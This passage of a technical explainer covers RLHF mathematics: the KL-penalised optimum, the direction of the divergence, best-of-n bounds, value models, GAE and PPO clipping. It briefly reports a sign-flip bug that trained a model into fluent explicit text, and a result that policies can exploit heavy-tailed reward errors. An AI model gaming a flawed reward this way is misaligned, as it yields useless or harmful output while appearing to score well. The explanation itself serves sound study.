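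| β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.000002 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

At the optimum, every answer has the same penalised reward, β log Z, which is 1.23 at β = 1, so shifting probability from one answer to another would gain nothing.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all the weights in the formula by the same factor, which cancels out, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't matter. Doubling every score, however, has the same effect as halving β, so Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward to a variance of 1 on the reference model's own text. They used a β of 0.1 for news summaries. At that value, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's odds against another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

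At the optimum, two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, so the penalty can preserve existing variety but cannot create any. For example, if the reference model is seven times as likely to answer "red" as "green" when asked for a colour of the rainbow, and the reward model scores both equally, the optimal policy is also seven times as likely to answer "red".

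If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, its probability stays at zero. As Zhao points out, neural language models nearly always give every token some probability, but the probability of a whole answer can still be extremely small. Even an excellent answer with such a low probability stays rare unless its reward is very large or β is very small.

PPO moves the policy toward this optimum, but a given run may stop short of it. For the review-classifier task, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward at each level of drift by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(reward/β). Their 124-million-parameter policy was still well below that estimate after two million training continuations, the number they used in their main experiments. More training closed most of the gap.

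Rearranging the formula gives the rewards that would make a given policy optimal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative to PPO, starts from this result.

### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. In the first wax example, the divergence from the reference model to the policy is 0.6 × log 3 + 0 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.50 nats, compared with 0.58 from the policy to the reference model. RLHF uses the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over what the policy writes. It therefore penalizes the policy heavily for giving answers that the reference model would almost never give, but only lightly for dropping answers that the reference model would give. For a policy that gives only the full wax answer, the reverse KL is 2.30 nats. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over what the reference model writes, and it is infinite for the same policy because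 that policy never gives the other two answers.

Swapping the direction changes the optimum. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the result for a forward penalty:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where λ is a number larger than every reward, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 1, the wax answers get 0.19, 0.14 and 0.67, which is slightly more concentrated on the full answer than under the reverse penalty. With β = 0.2 they get 0.04, 0.03 and 0.93. The full answer dominates in both cases, but the forward penalty leaves the others a few per cent each, where the reverse penalty all but eliminates them.

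GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a common textbook intuition about KL transfers poorly to a penalty added to a reward. The intuition is that reverse KL is "mode-seeking", meaning that it settles on one cluster of answers, and that forward KL is "mass-covering". With a reward, the direction determines a family of target distributions, and β determines which member of the family is the target. They find that both directions tend to specify concentrated targets when β is small or when many correct answers have equal rewards. The wax numbers and the rainbow example are consistent with this finding, since a forward penalty also leaves equally rewarded answers in their old ratio.

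The direction may still matter in practice, though the evidence is mixed and comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions on mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The reverse penalty worked better, probably because the forward one kept the policy's choices more random than was useful. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that mark answers only as right or wrong, where a natural target is the reference model restricted to its right answers. The reverse divergence from that target is infinite for any policy that can still write a wrong answer, so the standard objective cannot use the target directly. The paper argues that the reverse direction makes the policy collapse onto a few safe answers, and proposes a forward divergence to the target, which would reward covering all the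 right ones. This differs from the penalty in RLHF, which measures distance to the reference model.

### The reference as a prior and the reward as evidence

The optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley proposed this reading in 2022 in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Zhang's identity implies that maximising the objective is the same as minimising the policy's divergence from the posterior, which statisticians call variational inference.

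At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds for one answer over another are the reference model's odds multiplied by the labellers' preference odds under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reference model's odds for the full wax answer against the bare one are 1 to 6. A reward gap of 3 means that labellers would prefer the full answer at odds of about 20 to 1. The optimal policy's odds for the full answer are therefore 20 to 6, or about 3.3 to 1.

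Setting β below 1 is like counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose again that labellers prefer short answers to thorough ones 60 to 40, and that the reference model writes both equally often. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes short answers 60% of the time, matching the labellers' split. At β = 0.1, it raises the labellers' 1.5-to-1 odds to the tenth power, as if ten independent comparisons had all favoured short answers, and writes them 98% of the time. In ordinary Bayesian inference the data determine the strength of the evidence, but here developers choose β, so the analogy can't be used to determine what β should be.

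Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, uses this reading to argue that maximising reward alone is the wrong goal, even with a perfect reward. The policy that does so puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, whereas a language model should be able to produce varied text. Better exploration or a more accurate reward model would not prevent this collapse, because the collapsed policy is the optimum. In this view, the penalty is part of the problem's definition, not only a correction for an unreliable reward model.

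One objection is that some tasks need only a single best answer, such as one good summary of an article. Korbak grants that there is a case for this, but replies that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. If a chatbot must never swear, the target could be the reference model's distribution with every answer containing a swear word removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. If such answers made up 10% of the reference model's output, every other answer would become about 1.11 times as likely. Developers could train a policy towards that target, or they could sample from the reference model until they get an answer without a swear word.

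### Best-of-n as a yardstick for nats

Best-of-n sampling offers a feel for the size of a nat. It draws n answers from the reference model, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest. No parameters change, but the answers that come out follow a new distribution, which has its own KL divergence from the reference model. That divergence is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula above comes from ranking each answer by its percentile u, between 0 and 1, in the reference model's scores. If no answer ever repeats, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n answers and density 1 for a single draw. The formula is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first density to the second.

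| n | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Upper bound on win rate against one reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The win rates assume that the answer with the higher reward model score wins. They equal n/(n+1), the chance that the highest-scoring of n + 1 answers is among the first n.

Taking the best of 16 samples therefore produces a drift of about 1.8 nats. By comparison, the policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained to write 24-token continuations drifted a long way. The training targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. Best-of-n would need at least 1,100 samples to reach 6 nats and about 60,000 to reach 10.

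Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. For years researchers, including Stiennon and colleagues, had treated it as exact. The counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n always returns the better output, which is log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The gap is smaller for the three wax answers, where the best of 16 is the full answer 81% of the time and the true divergence is 1.62 nats.

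The formula overstates the divergence when the same answer appears more than once among the n samples. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With 16 samples and no answer more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for paragraph-length answers but not for one-word answers, which are much more likely to repeat.

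At the same KL divergence, π* and a best-of-n sampler can produce different text, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while π* also depends on the gaps between them. By definition, no policy at the same divergence has a higher average reward than π*. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL than reinforcement learning did. These results are consistent with the definition of π*, because the experiments measured win rate rather than average reward, and they tested trained policies, which only approximate π*.

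*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) removed the training problem by computing the exponential reweighting directly on 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. It measured quality with a separate "gold" reward that stood in for the true goal. The gain in quality grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward model, the same pattern as with best-of-n. Reweighting has a ceiling, though, since no weighting of 8,192 samples can be more than log 8,192, or 9 nats, from the unweighted set. (In that paper β multiplies the reward, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty.)

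### What the penalty protects

Staying close to the starting model seems to preserve what it could already do. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who trained models on new tasks and measured how much they forgot of old ones. Forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained models (R² of 0.96), even though they measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. They used forward KL, whereas the RLHF penalty uses reverse KL. They also found that models drift less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, so the penalty is not all that keeps a policy close to its starting model.

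The KL penalty can keep a model's text fluent without keeping its content acceptable, as a bug at OpenAI showed. Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write positive, happy continuations when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. As a result, training favoured the lowest-rated text while the penalty still kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit or offensive continuations as strongly negative, however cheerful they were. The model soon produced only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the opening passage was about.

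The formula for the optimum predicts this. Reversing the wax rewards to 0, −1 and −3 at β = 1 gives the bare answer a probability of 0.84 and the full method less than 0.01. This policy is 0.16 nats from the reference model, compared with 0.77 for the policy trained on the correct rewards. The penalty measures how unusual the policy's text is for the reference model, which may often produce bad text itself. Ziegler and colleagues' reference model had learned from web pages and novels, so it could presumably write explicit prose before the bug made training reward it.

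The penalty thus keeps a policy fluent, but the reward alone determines what the policy is trained to achieve. A reward can also be wrong in subtler ways than a reversed sign. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger errors become rarer only slowly, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward despite a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model.

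The researchers were asleep during the faulty run and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any labeller halt training if they saw something badly wrong.

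## From one score per answer to credit for each token

The penalised reward is one number for a whole answer, but training has to change the probabilities of individual tokens. Suppose a 200-token answer about candle wax scores well because of a single warning about scorching. If training makes all 200 tokens more likely, it mostly reinforces tokens that made no difference. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which choices earned a reward. PPO handles it with a second network that predicts, at each token, the reward the finished answer will get.

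### One decision or many

Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's training environment as a bandit problem, in which the system makes one choice, receives a reward and starts again. Here the choice is the whole answer. But they apply the KL penalty and estimate an advantage at every token, as if each token were a separate decision.

The two descriptions give the same total reward because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the reward model scores a three-token answer at 2.0, β is 0.1, and the log-ratios between the policy's and the reference model's token probabilities are 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0. Treated as a single choice, the answer gets a reward of 2.0 − 0.1 × 1.3 = 1.87. Treated token by token, the first token gets −0.05, the second gets 0.02, and the third gets 2.0 − 0.10 = 1.90 because the reward model's score is added at the last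 token. These rewards also add up to 1.87.

"Bandit" is a fair description of the environment, since each token only makes the text longer. But the policy still picks tokens one at a time, which matters when assigning credit. A method that treats the answer as one choice gives all three tokens the same credit, while a token-level method can give each its own.

### The policy gradient

Training should raise the average reward, which for one prompt is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible answers. Its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters has a convenient form. The derivative of log π is ∇π/π, so ∇π equals π∇log π, and

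$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

The first sum runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. The last expression is an average over answers the policy writes, so we can estimate it from a sample. For each sampled answer, the policy gradient method finds the change in parameters that would make that answer more likely, then moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the answer's reward.

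The derivation treats R as fixed, although the KL penalty inside it depends on the policy too. That dependence adds a term, −β times the average of ∇log π, which is always zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The same identity allows two improvements. First, log π(y) is a sum over tokens, and the rewards before a token are already fixed when the policy picks it. Those rewards contribute zero to the gradient on average and only add noise. We can therefore credit each token with only the sum of the rewards from that point on, called its return. In the example, the returns are 1.87, 1.92 and 1.90.

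Second, training can subtract from each return any number that doesn't depend on the token chosen. This number is called a baseline. Writing $s_t$ for the prompt and the tokens before $y_t$, $G_t$ for the return and $b$ for the baseline, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward can make the gradient estimate less noisy. Suppose a policy has one parameter and writes one of two answers with equal probability. Their rewards are 2 and 1, and ∇log π is 0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the worse one. Without a baseline, a sample gives an estimate of either 1.0 or −0.5, which average to the true gradient of 0.25. With a baseline of 1.5, both samples give exactly 0.25.

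If the reward model's arbitrary zero point shifted the scores to 102 and 101, the estimates without a baseline would be 51 and −50.5. Their average would still be 0.25, but estimating it accurately would take a very large number of samples. A bad baseline can add noise to the gradient estimate, but it never biases it.

### The value model and the advantage

A natural baseline is the value, which is the expected return from the current point in the text if the current policy writes the rest. The network that predicts it is called the value model. It has the same design as a reward model, but it predicts the return from a partial answer instead of scoring a finished one. It is trained to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the returns, and this training has to continue because the policy keeps changing.

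The advantage of a token is how much better things look after choosing it than before. In text, the prompt and the chosen tokens completely determine the next state, so the advantage is

$$A(s_t, y_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value model predicts 1.5 before the first token of the example, 1.6 before the second and 1.8 before the third. No reward remains after the last token, so the value there is zero. The one-step advantage estimates, usually written δ, are −0.05 + 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.05, then 0.02 + 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.22, then 1.90 − 1.8 = 0.10.

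These estimates are less accurate when the predictions in them are less accurate. An alternative that doesn't use later predictions is to subtract the current prediction from the observed return, which gives 0.37, 0.32 and 0.10. These values are right on average but noisy, because each token gets credit for everything that happened to go well after it.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, blends the two:

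$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the last token's advantage is 0.10, the second's is 0.22 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.315, and the first's is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.315 ≈ 0.35.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token reward | −0.05 | 0.02 | 1.90 |
| Predicted value before the token | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
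| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Researchers usually set it to 1 in RLHF, as Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues did. Almost all the reward arrives at the last token, so a discount of 0.99 would give the first token of a 200-token answer only 13% of it and favour short answers for no good reason.

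The other parameter, λ, sets how much GAE relies on the value model. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) writes GAE as a weighted average of estimates made by looking one token ahead, two tokens ahead and so on, up to the end of the answer. For the first token of the example, the estimates from looking one, two and three tokens ahead are 0.05, 0.27 and 0.37. With λ = 0.95, their weights are 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025, and the weighted average is again 0.35.

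Only the estimate that runs to the end of the answer uses none of the value model's predictions for later tokens, and its weight shrinks as the answer gets longer. Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95 for summaries of up to 48 tokens. At the first token of a 48-token summary, this estimate still has a weight of about 9%. With the same λ, its weight at the first token of a 500-token answer would be far less than a billionth.

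### Where the value model's weights come from

Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the value predictions. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value model its own weights, because training a shared network to predict value could damage the pretrained policy early in training. In a direct comparison, separate networks reached a clearly higher reward. However, a separate value model takes more memory. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, give a figure of 112 gigabytes for the value model of a 7-billion-parameter policy, including the data its optimiser stores.

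Separate weights also let developers start the value model from the reward model, as OpenAI did for both its summarisers and InstructGPT. The reward model is a reasonable starting point because it has already been trained on labellers' preferences and turns text into a score on the right scale.

A reward model learns to score only complete answers. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that it gives lower scores to text that stops early, because the text looks unfinished. Suppose a three-token answer is average at every step and scores 1.0. The value model should predict 1.0 before each token, which would make every advantage zero. If a value model copied from the reward model instead predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, GAE with λ = 0.95 gives advantages of 0.77, 0.50 and 0.10, so every token is wrongly treated as better than expected, especially the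 earliest ones.

### Failures on long answers

Yuan and colleagues, at ByteDance, found that this bias ruined training on competition mathematics, where a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. As soon as PPO began, accuracy fell and responses became much shorter. The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer and did not favour shorter responses, so they attributed the collapse to the inflated advantages of early tokens.

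Their first remedy was value pretraining. Before PPO starts, a frozen policy generates answers, and the value model learns to predict their actual returns. One hundred steps worked better than 50 or 150, and they suspect that longer pretraining overfits.

The second remedy was to use a different λ for each network. The value model's training target is its own prediction plus the GAE advantage, so with λ = 0.95 the final reward contributes almost nothing to the targets for early tokens. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the value model, so that it learned from the observed return, and kept 0.95 for the policy, which is more sensitive to noise.

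With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO solved 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Value pretraining alone raised this to 29.4%, and adding a separate λ for the policy raised it to 41.9%. Accuracy also depended on the value of the policy's λ. It was 34.3% at 0.9, about 41% to 42% at 0.95 and 0.99, and 29.4% at 1.

Yuan and colleagues argue that using a value model trained with a different λ from the policy's adds no bias to the policy gradient. This is true where the value model's prediction serves as the baseline, for the reason given earlier. But when the policy's λ is below 1, predictions also replace future rewards, and Wei and colleagues point out that errors in these predictions bias the gradient. For example, if the value model underestimates the reward for every answer that opens with a question, extra data will not correct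 the one-step advantages.

A follow-up from the same company, *VAPO* (2025), replaced the policy's fixed λ with one that depends on the answer's length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights in GAE add up to about 1/(1 − λ), so a token's advantage now draws on roughly the next 5% of the answer, compared with about 20 tokens at λ = 0.95. *VAPO* combined this rule with the two earlier remedies and four changes unrelated to the value model, then removed them one at a time:

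| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| All seven changes | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate λ for the two networks | 33 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |

Even under the new rule, the observed outcome has a weight of only about two in a billion at the first token of a long answer. Credit for early tokens still comes almost entirely from the value model, which helps explain why leaving out its pretraining did by far the most damage.

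These results come from one company's work on one kind of task, and the earlier experiments had no KL penalty. OpenAI started its value models from reward models and still got better summaries and better InstructGPT answers, so the bias evidently doesn't prevent improvement when answers are shorter. InstructGPT's answers were limited to about 1,000 tokens.

### Whether the predictions are accurate

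The standard measure of a value model is explained variance, which *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) defines as

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the same average every time scores 0. A negative score means subtracting the predictions makes the returns noisier. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the score's sign reliably predicts whether a value model helps or hurts training.

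Explained variance is sometimes negative in practice. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to carry out long tasks at a computer's command line, trains its value model on one full pass through the training tasks before the first policy update. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, explained variance was −39 when the value model's learning rate was ten times the policy's, and 0.11 when the rate was twenty times the policy's.

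Giving the value model information the policy doesn't get, such as a reference solution, can improve its predictions. This is legitimate because a baseline can use any information that doesn't depend on the token being chosen. In *Le Critique* (2026), value models with such information explained more of the variance in every environment tested. The gap was largest on Sudoku, where the policy's reward also improved most.

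A value model can have a high explained variance and still assign credit poorly. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO's value model on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter policy. They took the true value at each step of a solution to be the average result when the policy finished it 256 times from that point. The value model's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks, but even late in training only 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. For most of training, it was little better than chance at picking the best of five sampled next steps. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because later steps look less like its training data.

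A value model can have high explained variance even if it cannot distinguish a good next step from a bad one. If a policy solves half its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, a value model that predicts these success rates from the prompt alone has an explained variance of 0.81. It is still an excellent baseline, because it removes most of the noise caused by differences in prompt difficulty.

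That noise reduction can be useful on its own. In more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, Wei and colleagues compared PPO with a method whose baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. In mathematics, the best PPO version led by 1.9 to 2.7 points when each update used 4 or 16 answers, but had no lead at 1,024 or more. On command-line tasks of up to 64 turns, PPO led by as much as 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. Larger batches average away noise but don't remove the value model's bias, so the PPO versions that relied most on its predictions lost their lead first. The command-line experiment used only one training run per setting, and the value models in both experiments were pretrained and had access to reference solutions or grading tests.

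All these tests used tasks with checkable results. Value models may do better on chat answers, because these are usually shorter and a reward model scores them on a continuous scale rather than as right or wrong, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Denser credit and denser rewards

If the value model can't judge individual steps, one remedy is to estimate their values directly. Kazemnejad and colleagues drop the value model and, at each step of a solution, have the current policy finish the answer nine times. They use the average reward of the nine endings as the value at that step, and the change in value from one step to the next as the advantage for all the tokens in between. The value estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time.

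Generating the extra endings made each round of training up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. The two models still reached PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 and 3 times faster, respectively, because they needed far fewer rounds. Using more endings per step also improved results, at least up to nine. The same approach could work on the sentences of a chat answer, with the reward model scoring each ending.

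*Knowing When to Ask*, which trains models to use tools, keeps the value model but applies it to longer segments of text. A segment's advantage is the predicted value after it minus the predicted value before it, so both predictions must be accurate for the advantage to have the right sign. On held-out attempts, explained variance rose to 0.79 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter model. As the example of easy and hard problems shows, high explained variance alone doesn't prove that credit is assigned well.

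Another proposal is to change the reward so that the policy receives some of it before the last token. The effect depends heavily on how these rewards are defined. Suppose a scorer rates the wax answer at 1.0 before the first sentence, then at 1.2, 1.7 and 2.0 after each of three sentences. Giving the policy each improvement as a reward yields 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. These add up to the final score minus the 1.0 that every answer to this prompt starts with, so the best possible policy doesn't change. If the gradient uses full returns, the intermediate ratings work much like a baseline, speeding up learning when they are good and doing no lasting harm when they are bad.

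Giving a flat reward of 0.2 for each sentence that looks useful is riskier, because the policy can raise its total by padding the answer with more such sentences. Models that grade each step of a solution have to avoid this problem. They also need labels for each step, which cost more than labels for whole answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that several groups have tried to produce step labels automatically by sampling continuations.

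### Credit across a conversation

Training usually scores one reply and ends the episode there, even when the prompt contains earlier turns. Suppose a user asks, "How do I get wax out of this?" The reward model scores general advice at 1.0 and a question about the fabric at 0.4, so training favours the general advice. Suppose also that a user who answers "silk" then gets a reply that scores 2.5, while a user who got general advice ends up with one that scores 1.2. Asking about the fabric was the better choice, but it gets no credit for the later reply because the episode has already ended.

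Labellers face the same difficulty. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue that a labeller can't easily judge a clarifying question without seeing how the user responds and what the model does with the response. They give the example of a seller whose very high opening price looks like a mistake on its own but can be part of a good strategy.

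Their solution is to compare whole conversations. This changes the credit problem, because the text now includes the user's words, which the policy doesn't choose. The value of asking about the fabric has to average over what users might do next. If 80% reply and get the answer worth 2.5, while 20% leave with nothing, asking is worth 2.0. The KL penalty is simpler to extend. The user's words have the same probability under both policies, so they cancel out of the log-ratio, and the divergence for a conversation is the sum of the divergences at the policy's own turns, averaged over conversations.

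Shani and colleagues tested the idea on simulated lessons, built with Google's Gemini, in which a teacher guides a student through a topic. Written principles defined effective learning and guided the comparisons. The teacher was a T5 language model, which they trained in several ways. Both multi-turn methods clearly outperformed training in which each turn was judged separately. The first was a multi-turn version of RLHF with a reward model. The second, which did better still, learns directly from preferences, without Bradley–Terry scores. It seeks a policy that no other policy would beat in a comparison, so it can handle circular preferences. In a second simulation, where a car dealer tries to get a high price, learning from preferences between conversations worked about as well as learning from the sale price.

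These results come from simulated partners. A teacher that does well with a simulated student may have learned that student's habits, and pairs of real conversations are slower and more expensive to collect.

Another approach takes less computation because it keeps ordinary one-reply training and changes only the labels. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) simulated what would follow each candidate reply and labeled as preferred the one that led to better answers later. They tested the method on ambiguous questions, where each reading has its own correct answer. Models trained on these labels scored 5% higher on F1 than models trained on labels based only on the conversation so far. F1 combines the share of the correct answers that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. The method could also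 teach a model to answer directly when a question needed no clarification.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) addresses the problem that a policy trained on stored conversations learns to continue histories written by other models, and then performs worse when continuing its own. Its algorithm has the current policy hold a conversation up to a randomly chosen turn, write two different replies there, and continue each version to the end. It then adjusts the policy so that the change in the log-odds between the two replies matches the difference in final reward. The history before that turn is the same in both conversations, so it cancels out, and the algorithm needs no value model to supply a baseline. Other researchers have adapted DPO to whole dialogues, and the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes several versions, including one for agents that work through a task over many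 turns.

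## The PPO update and the full training loop

With an advantage for every token, the policy gradient gives a direction in which to change the policy's parameters, but not how large a change is safe. The gradient is an average over answers sampled from the current policy, so after the first update, the answers in the batch come from a policy slightly different from the one being trained. Developers could generate new answers after every update, but generation is usually the slowest part of training, so they want several updates from each batch. PPO makes this workable by correcting for the change in the policy and by removing the incentive for large changes.

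### The probability ratio

Suppose the old policy gave two answers with equal probability, and their rewards are 2 and 1. After an update, the policy gives them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so its average reward is 1.8, while the old batch averages 1.5. Importance sampling estimates the new average from the old batch by multiplying each reward by the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The weights here are 1.6 and 0.4, so the estimate is (1.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) / 2 = 1.8.

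PPO applies the same correction to each token. The probability ratio is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch. Training then tries to raise the average of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$, the ratio times the token's advantage. Before the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient of this average equals the ordinary policy gradient. After that, the ratio adjusts for how far the token's probability has moved.

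The adjustment is only partial because it accounts for the changed probability of a token given the text before it, but not for the changed probability of reaching that text. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens so far, and such products quickly become unmanageable. If each of 500 tokens became 2% more likely, the product would be about 20,000, so one answer would count as much as 20,000 others. Using one ratio per token avoids this, but the approximation is good only while the two policies are close.

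Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn against taking several steps on one batch with the plain policy gradient, because this often changed the policy enough to ruin it. Adding the ratio does not solve this problem. If a token's advantage is positive, $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ keeps growing as the token becomes more likely, so maximising it can push a probability of 0.20 towards 1 because of a single lucky answer.

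### Clipping

An earlier algorithm, TRPO, dealt with this by maximising the same average under a strict limit on the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. Solving that constrained problem is complicated, and the method does not work with networks that share parameters between the policy and the value model. PPO replaces the constraint with a change to the objective:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

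The clip function replaces any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε, and any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

If a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.26, the ratio is 1.3. With an advantage of +1, the unclipped and clipped terms are 1.3 and 1.2, and the objective uses the smaller, 1.2. That value stays the same if the probability rises further, so the gradient is zero. With an advantage of −1, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2, and the smaller is −1.3. This term still varies with the probability, so training continues to lower it. A token with a negative advantage can become more likely because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update for one token also changes the probabilities of others.

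| Probability goes from 0.20 to | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | No further push up |
| 0.26 | 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | Training pushes it back down |
| 0.14 | 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Training pushes it back up |
| 0.14 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | No further push down |

Taking the minimum therefore ignores a large change that would improve the objective but counts in full one that would make it worse. A limit on the ratio also affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot exceed a ratio of 1.11, so the upper limit does not affect it, while a token at 0.001 has no incentive applied to raise its probability beyond 0.0012.

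Schulman and colleagues compared several restraints on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million time steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1:

| Restraint on each update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Penalty on KL from the old policy, self-adjusting (best of three settings) | 0.74 |
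| Penalty on KL from the old policy, fixed (best of four settings) | 0.72 |

Some restraint was clearly necessary, although the negative average came from one task, where training without a restraint ended far below the random policy. The evidence for clipping over a KL penalty is weaker, because the choice of ε affected the results more than the choice between the two methods. The policies also had only two hidden layers of 64 units, so the experiment shows little about which restraint is best for language models.

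*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping in PPO limits the incentive to change the ratio, but does not limit the ratio itself or the KL divergence. One large step can move a token's ratio well outside the clipping range, and updates for other tokens can keep changing that ratio after the token's own gradient has gone to zero.

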